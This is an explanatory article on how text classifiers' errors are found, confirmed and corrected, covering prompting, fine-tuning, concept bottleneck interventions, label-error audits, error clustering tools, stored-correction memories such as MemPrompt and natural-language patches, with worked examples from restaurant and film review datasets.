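# Correcting a text classifier's errors by prompting, fine-tuning and concept intervention

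## Classifier errors and three ways to correct them

A text classifier is a program that assigns each text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam and not spam for e-mails, or one to five stars for restaurant reviews. Most classifiers are now built on a language model, a neural network that has learned statistical patterns from a large body of text, and all of them make mistakes. People who know the subject can often spot these mistakes, but correcting them is harder because no line of code contains the error and the output depends on millions or billions of numerical parameters. A person can tell the model about the error in its prompt (the text it takes as input), train the model further on the texts it got wrong, or change the human-readable properties from which it computes its answer.

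Tan, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning-Free Accountable Intervention for LLM Deployment*, print a review of a place in downtown Phoenix whose author likes the staff, the beer and the hip hop, and promises to come back. The correct rating in their data is four stars. Their classifier predicted five. Before it computes a rating, this classifier estimates four concepts, a concept being a property of the text that people can name and that bears on the label. The concepts here are food, service, ambiance and noise, and each can be positive, negative or unknown. The classifier rated all four as positive. The human annotators agreed on three but marked noise as unknown; perhaps the hip hop misled the model. (Plenty of readers would have given the review five stars too, and it is not always obvious that a supposed error is one.)

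A misprediction is a text with a wrong predicted label. It becomes a flagged case once a person marks it, usually with the right label. To correct this one by prompting, the person sends the review to a general language model with a note that five stars was wrong. The person could also include the review and its four stars in the prompt as an in-context example, a labelled text for the model to follow. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the model's parameters. The person adds the review, labelled "four stars", to a set of flagged cases and trains the model on them. The model then uses the changed parameters for every later review. In a concept intervention, the person changes only the noise concept, from positive to unknown, and the classifier recomputes the rating from the four concept values as four stars. In Tan and colleagues' example, their system, CLEAR, made this change automatically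 by activating more of its network, but a person can make it by hand in any classifier of this design.

### Fine-tuned classifiers and prompted models

A "classifier" here is either a fine-tuned classifier or a concept bottleneck model. A fine-tuned classifier is built on a backbone, which is a pretrained language model such as BERT or RoBERTa (both small by current standards). The backbone turns the text into a long list of numbers, its internal representation. A final layer, the classification head, combines those numbers into one score for each class. A standard formula converts the scores into probabilities, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label. *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) uses the notation x → z → y for this path from text to representation to label. A concept bottleneck model, the type of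 classifier in the Phoenix example, adds concepts between the representation and the label, so its path is x → z → c → y.

Suppose an ordinary fine-tuned classifier gave the Phoenix review a probability of 0.45 for five stars and 0.40 for four. A slight change in the parameters would be enough to correct the label, but it could also change the labels of other reviews near the same boundary, including some that the classifier had right.

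A prompted model has no classification head. The user writes an instruction, lists the permitted labels and appends the text, and the model generates a label as it would any other text. This is called zero-shot prompting if the prompt contains no labelled texts, and few-shot prompting if it contains a few. Valdes Gonzalez (2026) points out in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* that a developer can use a fine-tuned classifier's scores to find close calls, whereas commercial models hosted by a provider typically return only the label, or a measure of likelihood that is not comparable across model versions. The provider can also update the model at any time, and a prompt that corrected an error in the old version may not correct it in the new one.

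The two arrangements also differ in which corrections they allow. A small fine-tuned classifier maps text to scores and can't follow instructions, so a note such as "five stars was wrong" is just more text to classify. For this reason, the version of the CLEAR study that Tan, Peng and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in 2025 used GPT-4 for prompting and smaller backbones (BERT, OPT and T5) for the other methods. The study therefore compares different models as well as different methods.

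### Data splits and macro F1

Developers usually divide their labelled texts into three sets. The model learns from the training set. Developers use the development set, also called the validation set, to make choices such as when to stop training, and they use the test set only for the final score. Valdes Gonzalez, for instance, trained each classifier for up to four passes through the training data and measured it on the validation set after every pass. Valdes Gonzalez then chose which version to keep by its validation score, with a penalty for any gap between that score and the training score, and ran only the chosen version on the test set.

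Correcting errors can weaken the separation between training and test data. If a developer trains the classifier on errors flagged in the test set, the new test score partly measures whether the model has memorised the answers.

As for the score itself, the simplest is accuracy, the share of texts with the right label. It can hide poor performance on a rare class. Take 100 reviews, 80 of them positive and 20 negative, and a classifier that produces these results:

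| | Predicted positive | Predicted negative |
|---|---|---|
| Truly positive (80) | 76 | 4 |
| Truly negative (20) | 8 | 12 |

Accuracy is 88%, but the classifier does worse on negative reviews than on positive ones. Precision is the fraction of texts given a label that actually belong to that class. For the negative class it is 12 of 16, or 0.75. Recall is the fraction of texts in a class that received the correct label, which for the negative class is 12 of 20, or 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 0.67 for the negative class. For the positive class, precision is 0.90, recall 0.95 and F1 0.93. Macro F1 is the plain average of the class scores, so the 20 negative reviews count as much as the 80 positive ones. Here it is 0.80, or 80 when expressed as a percentage.

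The same number of corrections can therefore raise macro F1 by different amounts. Correcting two of the eight negative reviews that the classifier labeled positive raises it by 4.1 points, while correcting two of the four positive reviews labeled negative raises it by 2.6. Accuracy rises by two points in both cases.

*Macro F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019) found that researchers use the name "macro F1" for two formulas. One averages the F1 scores of the classes, as above. The other averages precision and recall over the classes and then takes the harmonic mean of those averages. The results differ by less than half a point in the example, but Opitz and Burst show that the gap can reach 50 points out of 100, and that one of the formulas favours classifiers whose errors are lopsided. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) finds the second formula harder to interpret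 because it mixes the precision of each class with the recall of all the others. Many of the gains that researchers report for correction methods are about one point, so it is worth checking that two papers use the same formula before comparing their scores.

Neither kind of classifier scores higher on every task on this measure. On film reviews, Valdes Gonzalez found a macro F1 of 94.8 for a fine-tuned RoBERTa, 96.1 for GPT-4o and 96.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On news topics, RoBERTa led with 94.6, against 91.4 for the better of the two commercial models. Stronger models have since overtaken both commercial ones. The fine-tuned model cost about $33 to run per million film reviews, against $843 for GPT-4o with the shorter of two prompts.

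### What a person can supply

A person giving feedback on a classifier's error may know only that the prediction is wrong, may also know the right label, or may know something about why the model made the mistake. Prompting, fine-tuning and concept intervention use this knowledge differently.

| Method | That the prediction is wrong | The right label | Why the model erred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Enough for a request to try again | Needed for an in-context example | Optional, in words |
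| Fine-tuning on flagged cases | Selects the texts to train on | Needed | Not used |
| Concept intervention | Shows where to look | Not entered | Needed, as the correct concept value |

With two classes, knowing that a label is wrong also means knowing the right one. If "positive" is wrong, the answer is "negative". Asking the model to try again therefore reveals the answer, and a model that switches its label whenever someone objects will look as though it has reconsidered. With ratings from one to five stars, knowing that "five" is wrong still leaves four possibilities.

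The third kind is the most demanding, and concept intervention uses only a narrow form of it. A person who resets the concept "noise" to "unknown" has identified the faulty intermediate value, but not why the model arrived at it. A correct concept value also doesn't guarantee a correct label, since the classifier may still weigh the concepts badly.

Tan and colleagues list prompting, fine-tuning and concept bottleneck models as methods that need "human labels", and CLEAR as one that does not. This is a fair description of the correction step, where the first three depend on a person to identify the mispredictions. But those three methods require quite different amounts of work, which the single heading does not show. It also leaves out the concept labels on the training texts, which people had to write before either CLEAR or an ordinary concept bottleneck model could learn anything about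 noise or service.

### Single-text and general corrections

A single-text correction changes the prediction for one text and leaves the classifier unchanged. Examples are resetting the noise value of the Phoenix review and asking a prompted model to look at the review again. If the next review also mentions music, the classifier may well make the same mistake. A general correction also changes how the classifier treats later texts. Fine-tuning always does this. Prompting does it when the developer adds an in-context example to the prompt used for every text, and concept intervention does it when the developer changes a concept's influence throughout the classifier.

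A general correction can produce newly broken cases, which are texts that the classifier labelled correctly before the correction and labels wrongly after it. In the severe form, catastrophic forgetting, a model loses earlier abilities as it trains on new cases. A single-text correction can at worst mislabel that one text, if the person making it was mistaken.

Correcting a single text through the model makes sense when a person knows something about the text but not its correct label. For example, a reader may be sure that a review says nothing about noise but have no firm view on how many stars it should get. Someone who already knows that the Phoenix review deserves four stars can enter the rating directly. Working through the model also keeps the recorded concepts and label consistent, which matters if someone will later have to justify the decision.

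The distinction affects how to read an experiment. When people correct test texts one at a time, the score rises roughly in proportion to the number of texts they handle, and the gain is little evidence of how the classifier will do on the next thousand. A gain from fine-tuning is evidence of future performance if it is measured on texts that played no part in the correction. The CLEAR study reports both kinds of gain in the same column of results, although a point of macro F1 means something different in each case.

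### Three datasets

Few datasets have human labels for both the concepts and the final class, so researchers often reuse the same ones. The largest is CEBaB (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022), which was built from 2,299 restaurant reviews on OpenTable. Paid online workers rewrote the reviews, changing one concept each time and keeping the rest the same, which brought the total to 15,089 texts. In the paper's toy example, the review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" is worth four stars. The rating drops to two if the lobster is terrible instead, and rises to five if the waiter is friendly. Five workers rated each text, and a label counts if at least three of them chose it.

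These rewritten pairs show how much each concept matters to human raters. Changing food from negative to positive adds 1.84 stars on average, while the same change in noise adds 0.72. Changing noise from positive to unknown, the correction in the Phoenix example, subtracts 0.47 stars, about enough to lower a borderline five to a four.

The labels are good but not perfect. About 88% of the texts have a majority rating, and Abraham and colleagues kept the rest out of the development and test sets. Some ratings are still odd. One real review, which complains that the restaurant was overbooked and ignored a reservation, has one star. In the copy of the data on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, a rewritten version has two stars even though it adds a complaint that the dining area was too loud. The CLEAR study used 1,755 training, 1,673 development and 1,685 test texts from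 CEBaB.

IMDB-C is much smaller. Tan, Yuan and colleagues drew 200 film reviews from the IMDB collection, and two master's students labelled each for acting, storyline, emotional arousal and cinematography, with a third person settling disagreements. The final label is positive or negative. The researchers deliberately kept the training set to 100 reviews, with 50 for development and 50 for testing, so each test review accounts for two percentage points of accuracy. RoBERTa reached a macro F1 of 82.5 with these 100 training reviews, whereas Valdes Gonzalez obtained 94.8 with 25,000, though on a different test set. Additional ordinary training data would probably have prevented many of the mispredictions on IMDB-C.

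For ASAP-C, Tan, Peng and colleagues took student essays from a 2012 competition in automated scoring and converted the original marks, from 0 to 100, into ten grades of equal size. Two students again labelled four concepts: content, reasoning, language and supportiveness. There are 1,005 essays for training, 281 for development and 283 for testing. The model predicts the grade as a number, so researchers score it by its distance from the true grade, and lower is better. For one essay, about the author's lack of patience, the model predicted an 8 when the true grade was 6. That is a larger error than predicting a 7, but both would count as equally wrong if the grades were treated as class labels.

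## Finding errors and confirming that they are errors

On a labelled dataset such as CEBaB, a program can find candidate errors by listing every text where the prediction and the label differ. Once a classifier is in use, the texts it receives have no labels, so somebody has to read them to find candidates. With either method, some of the suspected errors will turn out to be correct predictions.

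To find and confirm a classifier's errors, a team selects texts to review, labels each one, resolves disagreements and groups the errors by cause. The labeling works best if at least two people label each text independently, without seeing the classifier's prediction, and then compare labels.

In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) looked for wrong labels in four datasets for judging whether a short text is factually consistent with a source. Two of the researchers labelled 222 disputed texts independently, in random order and with the existing labels hidden. They agreed on 75.7% at first and on 93.2% after discussing the rest. Of the labels that changed in the discussion, 69% went from "consistent" to "inconsistent" because one researcher had spotted a contradiction that the other had overlooked, so either of them working alone would have missed many errors.

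Percentage agreement can overstate how reliable reviewers are. Two people who each tick "right" on a random 90% of texts will agree on 82% of them by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). Researchers therefore also report kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). It is 0 for guesswork and 1 for perfect agreement. For the two experts, kappa rose from 0.49 to 0.85. Untrained online workers on the same task agreed 60.5% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.07.

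Discussion can't reveal an error that both reviewers miss. One remedy is to mix in control texts with a known right answer and count the reviewer's own mistakes. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), which checks labels in image datasets, corrects its estimates with the formula

p = (p_obs − f_w) / (1 − f_w − f_c)

Here p_obs is the share of items that the reviewer marks as wrong, f_w is the share of correct items that the reviewer rejects, and f_c is the share of wrong items that the reviewer accepts. For that study's annotator, f_w was 0 and f_c was 29%. If a reviewer with the same error rates marks 10% of a classifier's predictions as wrong, about 14% (0.10 / 0.71) are probably wrong.

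### How much reading it takes

If a classifier gets a share e of its texts wrong, a reviewer who reads at random needs about k/e texts to find k errors. At an error rate of 20%, 100 errors take about 500 texts, or 4.2 hours at an assumed 30 seconds per text. The cost grows as the classifier improves:

| Error rate | Texts to read for 100 errors | Hours at 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 500 | 4.2 |
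| 10% | 1,000 | 8.3 |
| 5% | 2,000 | 16.7 |
| 2% | 5,000 | 41.7 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 83.3 |

These figures are averages, and at 20%, chance alone can put the total anywhere from about 410 to 590 texts. A second reviewer doubles the hours. Thirty seconds may be enough to check a restaurant review but not a student essay. The online workers in Nahum and colleagues' study spent about three minutes on each answer that the researchers accepted. At that pace, 500 texts would take 25 hours.

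The team also has to read more reviews if it wants errors of a particular kind. The classifier in the macro F1 example made 12 errors per 100 reviews, but only four of them were positive reviews labelled negative. Collecting 100 of those would mean reading 2,500 reviews.

If the texts are already labelled, people need to check only those where the label and the prediction differ, but there can still be many. *Learning From How Humans Correct* (Guo, 2021) describes a company dataset of 2.04 million labelled texts, of which 300,000 had a label that differed from the classifier's prediction. At 30 seconds each, checking them would take 2,500 hours.

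### Where to look first

Reviewing a random sample of texts gives an unbiased estimate of the share of errors among all texts, but it can miss rare errors. A mistake that affects one text in a thousand has a 61% chance of not appearing in a sample of 500.

Reviewers find errors faster if they read the least confident predictions first. When Tan and colleagues plotted their classifier's concept predictions, the wrong ones tended to have lower confidence and higher entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over the options. CLEAR uses the same signal to identify its likely errors. Suppose that a classifier makes 200 errors in 1,000 texts and that half of them fall in the least confident fifth. A reviewer who reads only that fifth finds 100 errors in 1.7 hours, instead of the 4.2 hours it would take reading in random order, but misses the other 100 errors among the more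 confident predictions.

A sample chosen this way also can't be used to estimate the overall error rate, which would appear to be 50% in the example. *Fear Is Not Always Fear* (2026) includes an audit of 240 texts with emotion labels, 180 of which the researchers picked because they looked suspicious. The paper cautions that the sample is not representative for estimating the overall error rate.

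User reports take the developer little effort to collect and come from people who often know what the text meant. But users report only the errors they notice and mind. Someone whose e-mail goes to a stranger's spam folder may never find out, and a restaurant owner has little reason to complain that the classifier gave a lukewarm review five stars. The developer also can't calculate an error rate from the number of complaints without knowing how many people saw an error and didn't report it.

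A reviewer who suspects that a classifier makes a certain kind of error can write test cases to check for it. The best-known method is CheckList, which Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Beyond Accuracy*. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) summarises its three types of test. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple texts with an obvious label, such as "The food was not good". An invariance test changes something that should not matter, such as the name of the city, and checks that the label stays the same. A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the label in a known direction, such as adding that the waiter was rude.

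In a user study by Ribeiro and colleagues, practitioners with CheckList wrote twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs. A team responsible for a commercial sentiment classifier also used it to find new bugs, even though they had already tested the model extensively. In AdaTest, a 2022 successor by Ribeiro and Scott Lundberg, a language model proposes further tests and a person keeps the useful ones. Both methods miss errors that no test covers, and a failed test doesn't show how often similar texts occur in practice. It therefore makes sense to spend part of the reviewing time checking a random sample to estimate the error rate, and the rest on whichever method finds errors fastest.

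### When the label is wrong

A suspected error may be a correct prediction compared with a wrong label. The text may also be ambiguous, or competent readers may disagree about how to label it.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured how common label errors are in the test sets of ten widely used datasets. They used a model's predicted probabilities to flag labels that might be wrong, then showed each flagged label (or a random sample, for the two largest datasets) to five online workers. A label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five supported it. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels in the test sets were wrong, with 2.9% for IMDB film reviews and an estimated 3.9% for Amazon product reviews. Only 51% of the flagged labels turned out to be errors.

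The IMDB figure represents 725 of 25,000 reviews. A majority of workers chose the opposite label for only 173 of them, so clear labelling mistakes make up about 0.7% of the test set. The other 552, most of the supposed errors, are reviews on which the workers reached no majority.

Even a small share of wrong labels becomes a problem once the classifier is good. Take a two-class task where a share l of the labels is wrong, and assume that label errors and classifier errors are unrelated. The share of apparent errors that are really label errors is then

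(1 − e)l / [(1 − e)l + e(1 − l)]

If 3% of a dataset's labels are wrong, the label is wrong in 11% of disagreements with a classifier that errs on 20% of texts, 37% with one that errs on 5%, and 60% with one that errs on 2%. Fine-tuning the last classifier on the dataset's labels for every disagreement would train it mostly on wrong labels.

Researchers now use language models to find suspicious labels. Nahum and colleagues combined GPT-4 and PaLM 2 and had two experts check every case where the models disagreed with the dataset. The models disagreed with between 18% and 39% of the labels, depending on the dataset, and the experts found that between 6% and 21% of all labels were wrong. In three of the four datasets, the original label was right more often than the models when the two conflicted. When the models' confidence was above 95%, more than two-thirds of the disputed labels were wrong.

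Correcting the labels changed the ranking of the classifiers. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83%, while DeBERTa, a small fine-tuned model, fell from second place to eighth out of nine. Nahum and colleagues suggest that DeBERTa had learned the flaws in its training labels. That is plausible, but the study's design also favours GPT-4, because the experts re-examined only the labels that the language models had disputed. Corrections could therefore turn the language models' apparent errors into correct answers, but never the reverse.

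Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 benchmark questions. Stronger models match the official answer more often than weaker ones when a question is merely hard, but less often when the official answer is wrong. Land and Bikel therefore fitted two curves to each question, one assuming that an arbitrarily strong model would always match the official answer and one assuming that it never would. They flagged the question if the second curve fitted better.

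Of the flagged questions, 81% had a wrong official answer or no single right answer, compared with 3% of the rest. Among the 200 most suspicious, 95% were plain mistakes. A much simpler method, counting how many of the ten strongest models disagree with the official answer, reached 91.5%. These results should be applied to text classifiers with caution, because the questions were multiple-choice items and comparisons between two or more answers, and language models rather than people gave the final verdicts.

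Annotation error rates depend heavily on the task. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) reports that about 42% of the items it checked in two datasets for translating English into formal logic had annotation errors, and that correcting them raised language models' accuracy by 11 to 23 percentage points. Labeling reviews by sentiment is far easier.

Some disagreements are about how to define a category. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a language model's labels differed from human ones on 13.6% of texts, most often because the model labelled a text hateful and people had labelled it not hateful. Such one-sided disagreement suggests that the model and the people apply different standards. Checking more texts won't settle this, so the team has to decide what counts as hateful and write that down.

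The evidence on label quality is patchy for the CLEAR study's own datasets. Tan and colleagues report a "strict quadruple matching F1 score" of 87.3% between the two students who labelled ASAP-C, with a third expert deciding the disputed cases. This score treats one student's labels as predictions and the other's as the truth, so it is not the share of labels on which they agreed. The name suggests that a match counts only if four elements coincide, in which case agreement on any single concept would be higher. The score covers the concepts but not the essay grades. For CEBaB, *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports that five annotators agreed on the service concept 92.9% of the time on average.

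### What reviewers see while they judge

Reviewers can work faster if the screen already shows the model's answer, but the answer may sway them. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which labels texts for attributes of the speaker, therefore showed annotators the model's output only after they had made their first judgement. An expert then ruled on the disagreements. The late comparison still revealed cases that the model had caught and annotators had missed, such as an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which they had failed to label as coming from a vegetarian.

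Guo, by contrast, showed the people who relabelled the 300,000 texts both the old human label and the model's prediction. After retraining on the new labels, accuracy on the test set rose from 83.3% to 91.7%. But the same people had relabelled the test set in the same way, so any bias towards the model's predictions would also have raised the score. In a separate check of 5,000 texts from the company's database, accuracy rose from 88.0% to 97.2%. Most of the gain is probably real, unless the people who judged those texts also saw the predictions.

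Explanations and confidence scores may not help people spot wrong predictions. In a 2021 experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, which included judging the sentiment of reviews, explanations made people more likely to accept a model's answer whether or not it was right. Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy found in 2020 that confidence scores helped people judge when to trust a model that predicted incomes, but didn't make their final decisions more accurate. This is a reason for a team looking for errors to use confidence scores to choose which texts to review, but hide the scores from the reviewers.

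### One-off errors and systematic ones

A misprediction is a one-off if the classifier gets most similar texts right, and systematic if it gets similar texts wrong too. If the error is systematic, it is worth changing the classifier rather than only the one label.

Systematic errors often come from shortcuts, which are patterns that happen to go with a label in the training data. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, most training reviews that mention food are positive, so the classifier labels a complaint about a Thai steak as positive. The words "Thai steak" never occurred in training, but their internal representation in the classifier is close to those of other foods.

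Zhou and colleagues measure such shortcuts with a score called Bias@C. For two classes, it compares accuracy on texts with and without the concept, separately for each true label. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of the positive reviews that mention food and 90% of those that don't, a difference of +5 points. On negative reviews, it is right on 82% of those that mention food and 90% of those that don't, a difference of −8 points. Bias@C is the first difference minus the second, which is 13 points here and would be about zero without a shortcut.

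For DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the score was 12.1 for music in IMDB reviews and 11.6 for style in Amazon shoe reviews. It was between 1.4 and 3.7 for the other four concepts in those two datasets. Zhou and colleagues then removed from the training data all the negative reviews that mentioned the concept. As expected, the score for colour in shoe reviews rose from 1.4 to 15.0, but the score for music fell from 12.1 to 8.3, so the imbalance in the training labels evidently doesn't fully explain the scores.

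A cluster of errors can also arise by chance. If a classifier errs on 10% of texts, a group of 20 texts has only about a 1% chance of containing six or more errors. But a reviewer who looks through 30 such groups has a 29% chance of finding at least one with that many errors. It is safer to identify a suspected weakness in one set of texts and test for it in another.

Overall scores are little help in finding systematic errors, which can be too small to affect them noticeably. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) describes classifiers trained on a language model's labels to detect hateful TikTok comments. Comments about border control made up about 1% of the test set but four to five times that share of the false alarms. There were only about 11 of these comments, so removing them changed macro F1 by at most 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1.

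Several tools help to group errors. Hedderich, Klakow and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Classification Errors Through Interpretable Token Patterns*, search for combinations of words that distinguish wrong predictions from correct ones. Menon and Srivastava (2024), in *DISCERN*, produce descriptions in plain English. Their system sorts the validation texts into clusters by meaning and keeps the clusters where the classifier errs more than average. A language model describes what the texts in a cluster have in common, and a second model checks the description against texts inside and outside it. The first model rewrites the description, up to five times, until it fits more than 80% of the cluster and less than 20% of the other texts. For one cluster of misclassified news articles, the result was that they report debates over legal and regulatory issues in the internet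 and technology sectors. (In the Clarify system, a person writes such a description instead.)

Menon and Srivastava tested whether the descriptions help people by asking 24 online workers to decide whether new texts belonged to an error-prone cluster. Workers who had read a description were right 79.2% of the time and slightly faster than those who had seen example texts instead, who were right 62.5% of the time. The study is small, with six texts per person, and the workers judged whether a text resembled earlier failures, not whether a prediction was wrong.

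Menon and Srivastava also used the descriptions to generate new training texts. With 1,000 of these texts, DistilBERT's accuracy on news topics rose from 75.8% to 83.4%. It reached 80.7% when the language model generated texts from examples alone. On question types and on tweets about COVID, using descriptions was better than using examples alone by about one point. They measured these accuracies on the validation set, where they had also found the error clusters, so gains on fresh texts may be smaller.

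A description shows what the failed texts have in common, but that may not have caused the failure. Bias@C has the same limitation, because negative reviews that discuss music may be harder to classify for some other reason. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tests the cause directly. A language model edits a suspected pattern out of a text while keeping the meaning relevant to the label, a second model checks the edit, and the researchers measure how much the classifier's probability changes.

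In Ravuru and Srivastava's main dataset, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears. That alone doesn't show that a classifier relies on the word. Of ten suspected patterns, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six, and the patterns associated with contradiction had no effect on RoBERTa. Ravuru and Srivastava found no surface pattern that their sentiment classifier relied on, although Zhou and colleagues had measured a large bias for music in film reviews. The two results are compatible if the classifier responds to the concept of music rather than to particular words, or if the reviews that mention music are harder to classify.

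A person can run the same test by hand on a flagged case. If a film review has a suspicious label, they can cut the sentence about the music, check that the review still deserves the same label, and classify it again. If the prediction changes, they can make the same edit to a dozen other reviews that mention music to see whether the problem is wider than one text.

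## Correcting by prompt

The quickest way to correct a confirmed error is usually to write the correction in the prompt. This doesn't change the model's parameters, so the correction lasts only as long as it stays in the prompt.

### Four forms of correction

The simplest form is an objection. For the Phoenix review, the prompt might be:

> You gave this review five stars. That is wrong. Read it again and choose a rating from one to five stars.

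The model now has its first answer and the objection in its input, and it generates a new rating. This may be four stars, but it may also be three, or five again. The next review arrives in a fresh prompt without the objection, so this is a single-text correction. (The CLEAR study corrected GPT-4 by prompt, one text at a time.)

The person can also add the flagged case to the prompt as an in-context example:

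> Rate each review from one to five stars. The review "(text of the Phoenix review)" has four stars. How many stars does the review "(text of the new review)" have?

If the developer keeps the example in the prompt for every later review, the correction applies to all of them. But the example doesn't include the reason for the four-star rating. The model could infer that hip hop doesn't justify a fifth star, or merely that four is a common rating. Examples also make every request longer, and twenty 100-word reviews add 2,000 words.

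A rule gives the reason directly:

> Rate the review from one to five stars. Do not count praise for the music as a reason for a fifth star, because it is not praise for the noise level.

The rule is short and covers reviews that look nothing like the flagged one, but it can do more damage than an example. Some diners do give five stars because of the music, and the rule could make the classifier misjudge reviews of theirs that it previously got right. One flagged case is not enough to tell whether the rule is good.

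Finally, a program can store each correction and add it to the prompt only when a similar text comes in:

> Rate this review from one to five stars: "(text of a new review that mentions a jazz band)". Note from an earlier correction: praise for the music does not indicate the noise level.

This keeps the prompt short and leaves unrelated texts alone, provided that the program retrieves the right notes.

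### Storing corrections and finding them again

*MemPrompt* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that stores users' corrections and adds them to later prompts for GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI. In the paper's opening example, a user asks for a word similar to "good" and GPT-3 answers "wood", which sounds similar. The user explains that "similar to" means similar in meaning, and the system stores the question with the explanation. When someone later asks for a word similar to "surprised", the system finds the closest stored question and, if the match is close enough, appends its explanation to the new question. The prompt also contains a few worked examples of questions with explanations attached, which show the model how to use them.

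GPT-3 also outputs its interpretation of each question, for instance as a request for a homophone. A user can correct this interpretation without knowing the right answer, which is useful because people often ask a model questions they can't answer themselves.

The experiments simulated users with an oracle, a program with access to the right answers, which supplied the correct explanation after a mistake. On questions about synonyms, homophones and the like, GPT-3 interpreted 37% correctly without the memory and 98% with it. Filling the prompt with the most recent corrections, relevant or not, achieved 80% and cost about three times as much. On unscrambling words, this cruder method did as well as retrieval (91% against 90%). Both tasks are easy for a memory because they have only a few kinds of question, and one explanation can settle all the questions of a kind.

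Two other tasks are closer to text classification. In both, GPT-3 classified the behaviour in a described situation as acceptable or not. Accuracy rose from 48.3% to 60.0% when the feedback named one of ten moral categories, and from 34.4% to 45.2% when it was a principle in free text. With free-text feedback, a standard search method raised accuracy only to 38.5%, so more than half of the gain came from a better method that Madaan and colleagues designed for the purpose.

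The search is difficult because the method assumes that similar texts lead to similar errors, and texts can be similar in the wrong respect. Falsifying a time sheet and telling your parents that you are studying when you are at a party have almost no words in common, but both are lies to someone in authority. Texts can also share a topic but raise different moral questions. One person in the data looked up a former girlfriend on Instagram and was pleased to find her less pretty than before. The program retrieved a note about looking at someone's social media, and GPT-3 judged the behaviour good. The reference answer was that it is bad to judge people by their looks. In a sample of cases that GPT-3 had apparently misunderstood, 18% were retrieval failures of this kind.

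Real users would also make mistakes, disagree with one another and sometimes give harmful feedback on purpose, none of which the experiments cover. A wrong note in the memory affects every later text that resembles the one it was written about, until someone finds and deletes it.

### Language patches

A rule should change the predictions it applies to and leave the rest alone. Murty, Manning and colleagues (2022), in *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches*, built a classifier that treats these as two separate problems. A language patch is a sentence of the form "if c, then q", such as "if food is described as bomb, then food is good". For a text x, the classifier computes

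new prediction = g(x, c) · I(x, q) + [1 − g(x, c)] · f(x)

Here f(x) is the original prediction, a probability for each label. The gate g(x, c) estimates the probability that the condition c holds for this text. The interpreter I(x, q) gives a prediction that takes the consequence q into account. The final prediction is I(x, q) when the gate is 1 and f(x) when it is 0.

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the original classifier gives "The tacos were the bomb" a 0.30 probability of being positive. If the gate is 0.90 and the interpreter's output is 0.95, the new probability is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.30, or about 0.89, and the label changes to positive. For a review reporting that the police found a bomb in the restaurant, the gate should be low. With a gate of 0.05 and an original probability of 0.10, the new probability is about 0.14, even if the interpreter's output is still 0.95.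 When there are several patches, the classifier uses the one with the highest gate value.

Some patches specify the label, for example "if review gives 1 or 2 stars, then label is negative", and the interpreter returns that label. Others, like the one about "bomb", supply a fact that the classifier has to combine with the rest of the text.

The classifier, built on T5-large, must be trained before it can use patches. Murty and colleagues first trained it on ordinary sentiment data, then on artificial sentences with matching patches. Many of these sentences contained invented words such as "wug", which meant "good" in one example and "bad" in another, so the classifier could get the label right only by using the patch. After this training, a developer can add, edit or delete patches without training the classifier again.

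Murty and colleagues compared this system with simply inserting the patch before the text, as one would in a prompt. They wrote test sentences in which a patch either should or should not make a difference. A patch about weird food, for instance, should affect "The pizza at the restaurant was weird" but not "The waiter was weird". The sentiment results, in percent, were:

| | Correct where a label patch applies | Unchanged where it doesn't | Correct where a fact patch matters | Unchanged where it doesn't |
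|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 50.0 | – | 59.1 | – |
| Patch inserted in the input | 68.7 | 63.8 | 64.3 | 85.4 |
| Gate and interpreter | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

On deliberately tricky sentences, inserting a label patch in the input changed more than a third of the predictions that it should have left alone. But on 500 real restaurant reviews from Yelp, the inserted patches left 98.4% of the predictions unchanged where they did not apply. Where they did apply, they raised the share of reviews given the intended label only from the original classifier's 91.5% to 92.3%, compared with 95.8% for the full system.

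To correct real errors, Murty and colleagues read 10 to 20 wrong predictions from an area where the classifier was weak and wrote a few patches. Two patches about star ratings raised accuracy on Yelp reviews containing the word "star" from 93.1% to 94.5%. Patches for slang raised accuracy on reviews with words such as "bomb" and "dope" from 89.1% to 93.2%. Accuracy stayed at 100% on a control test that used the same words in their ordinary sense, whereas inserting the patches in the input reduced it to 70.1%.

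Together, seven patches raised F1 from 65.5 to 72.9 on a different task, deciding whether a text says that two people are married. Six of the seven lowered F1 when used alone, one of them to 49.4. The gate often opened for texts that did not meet a patch's condition, and with only one patch available there was no better one to select. Even with all seven, the selected patch applied in 43% of the cases where the prediction changed. Testing the patches one at a time would therefore have been a poor way to judge them, and the higher F1 does not mean that the classifier was following the rules as written.

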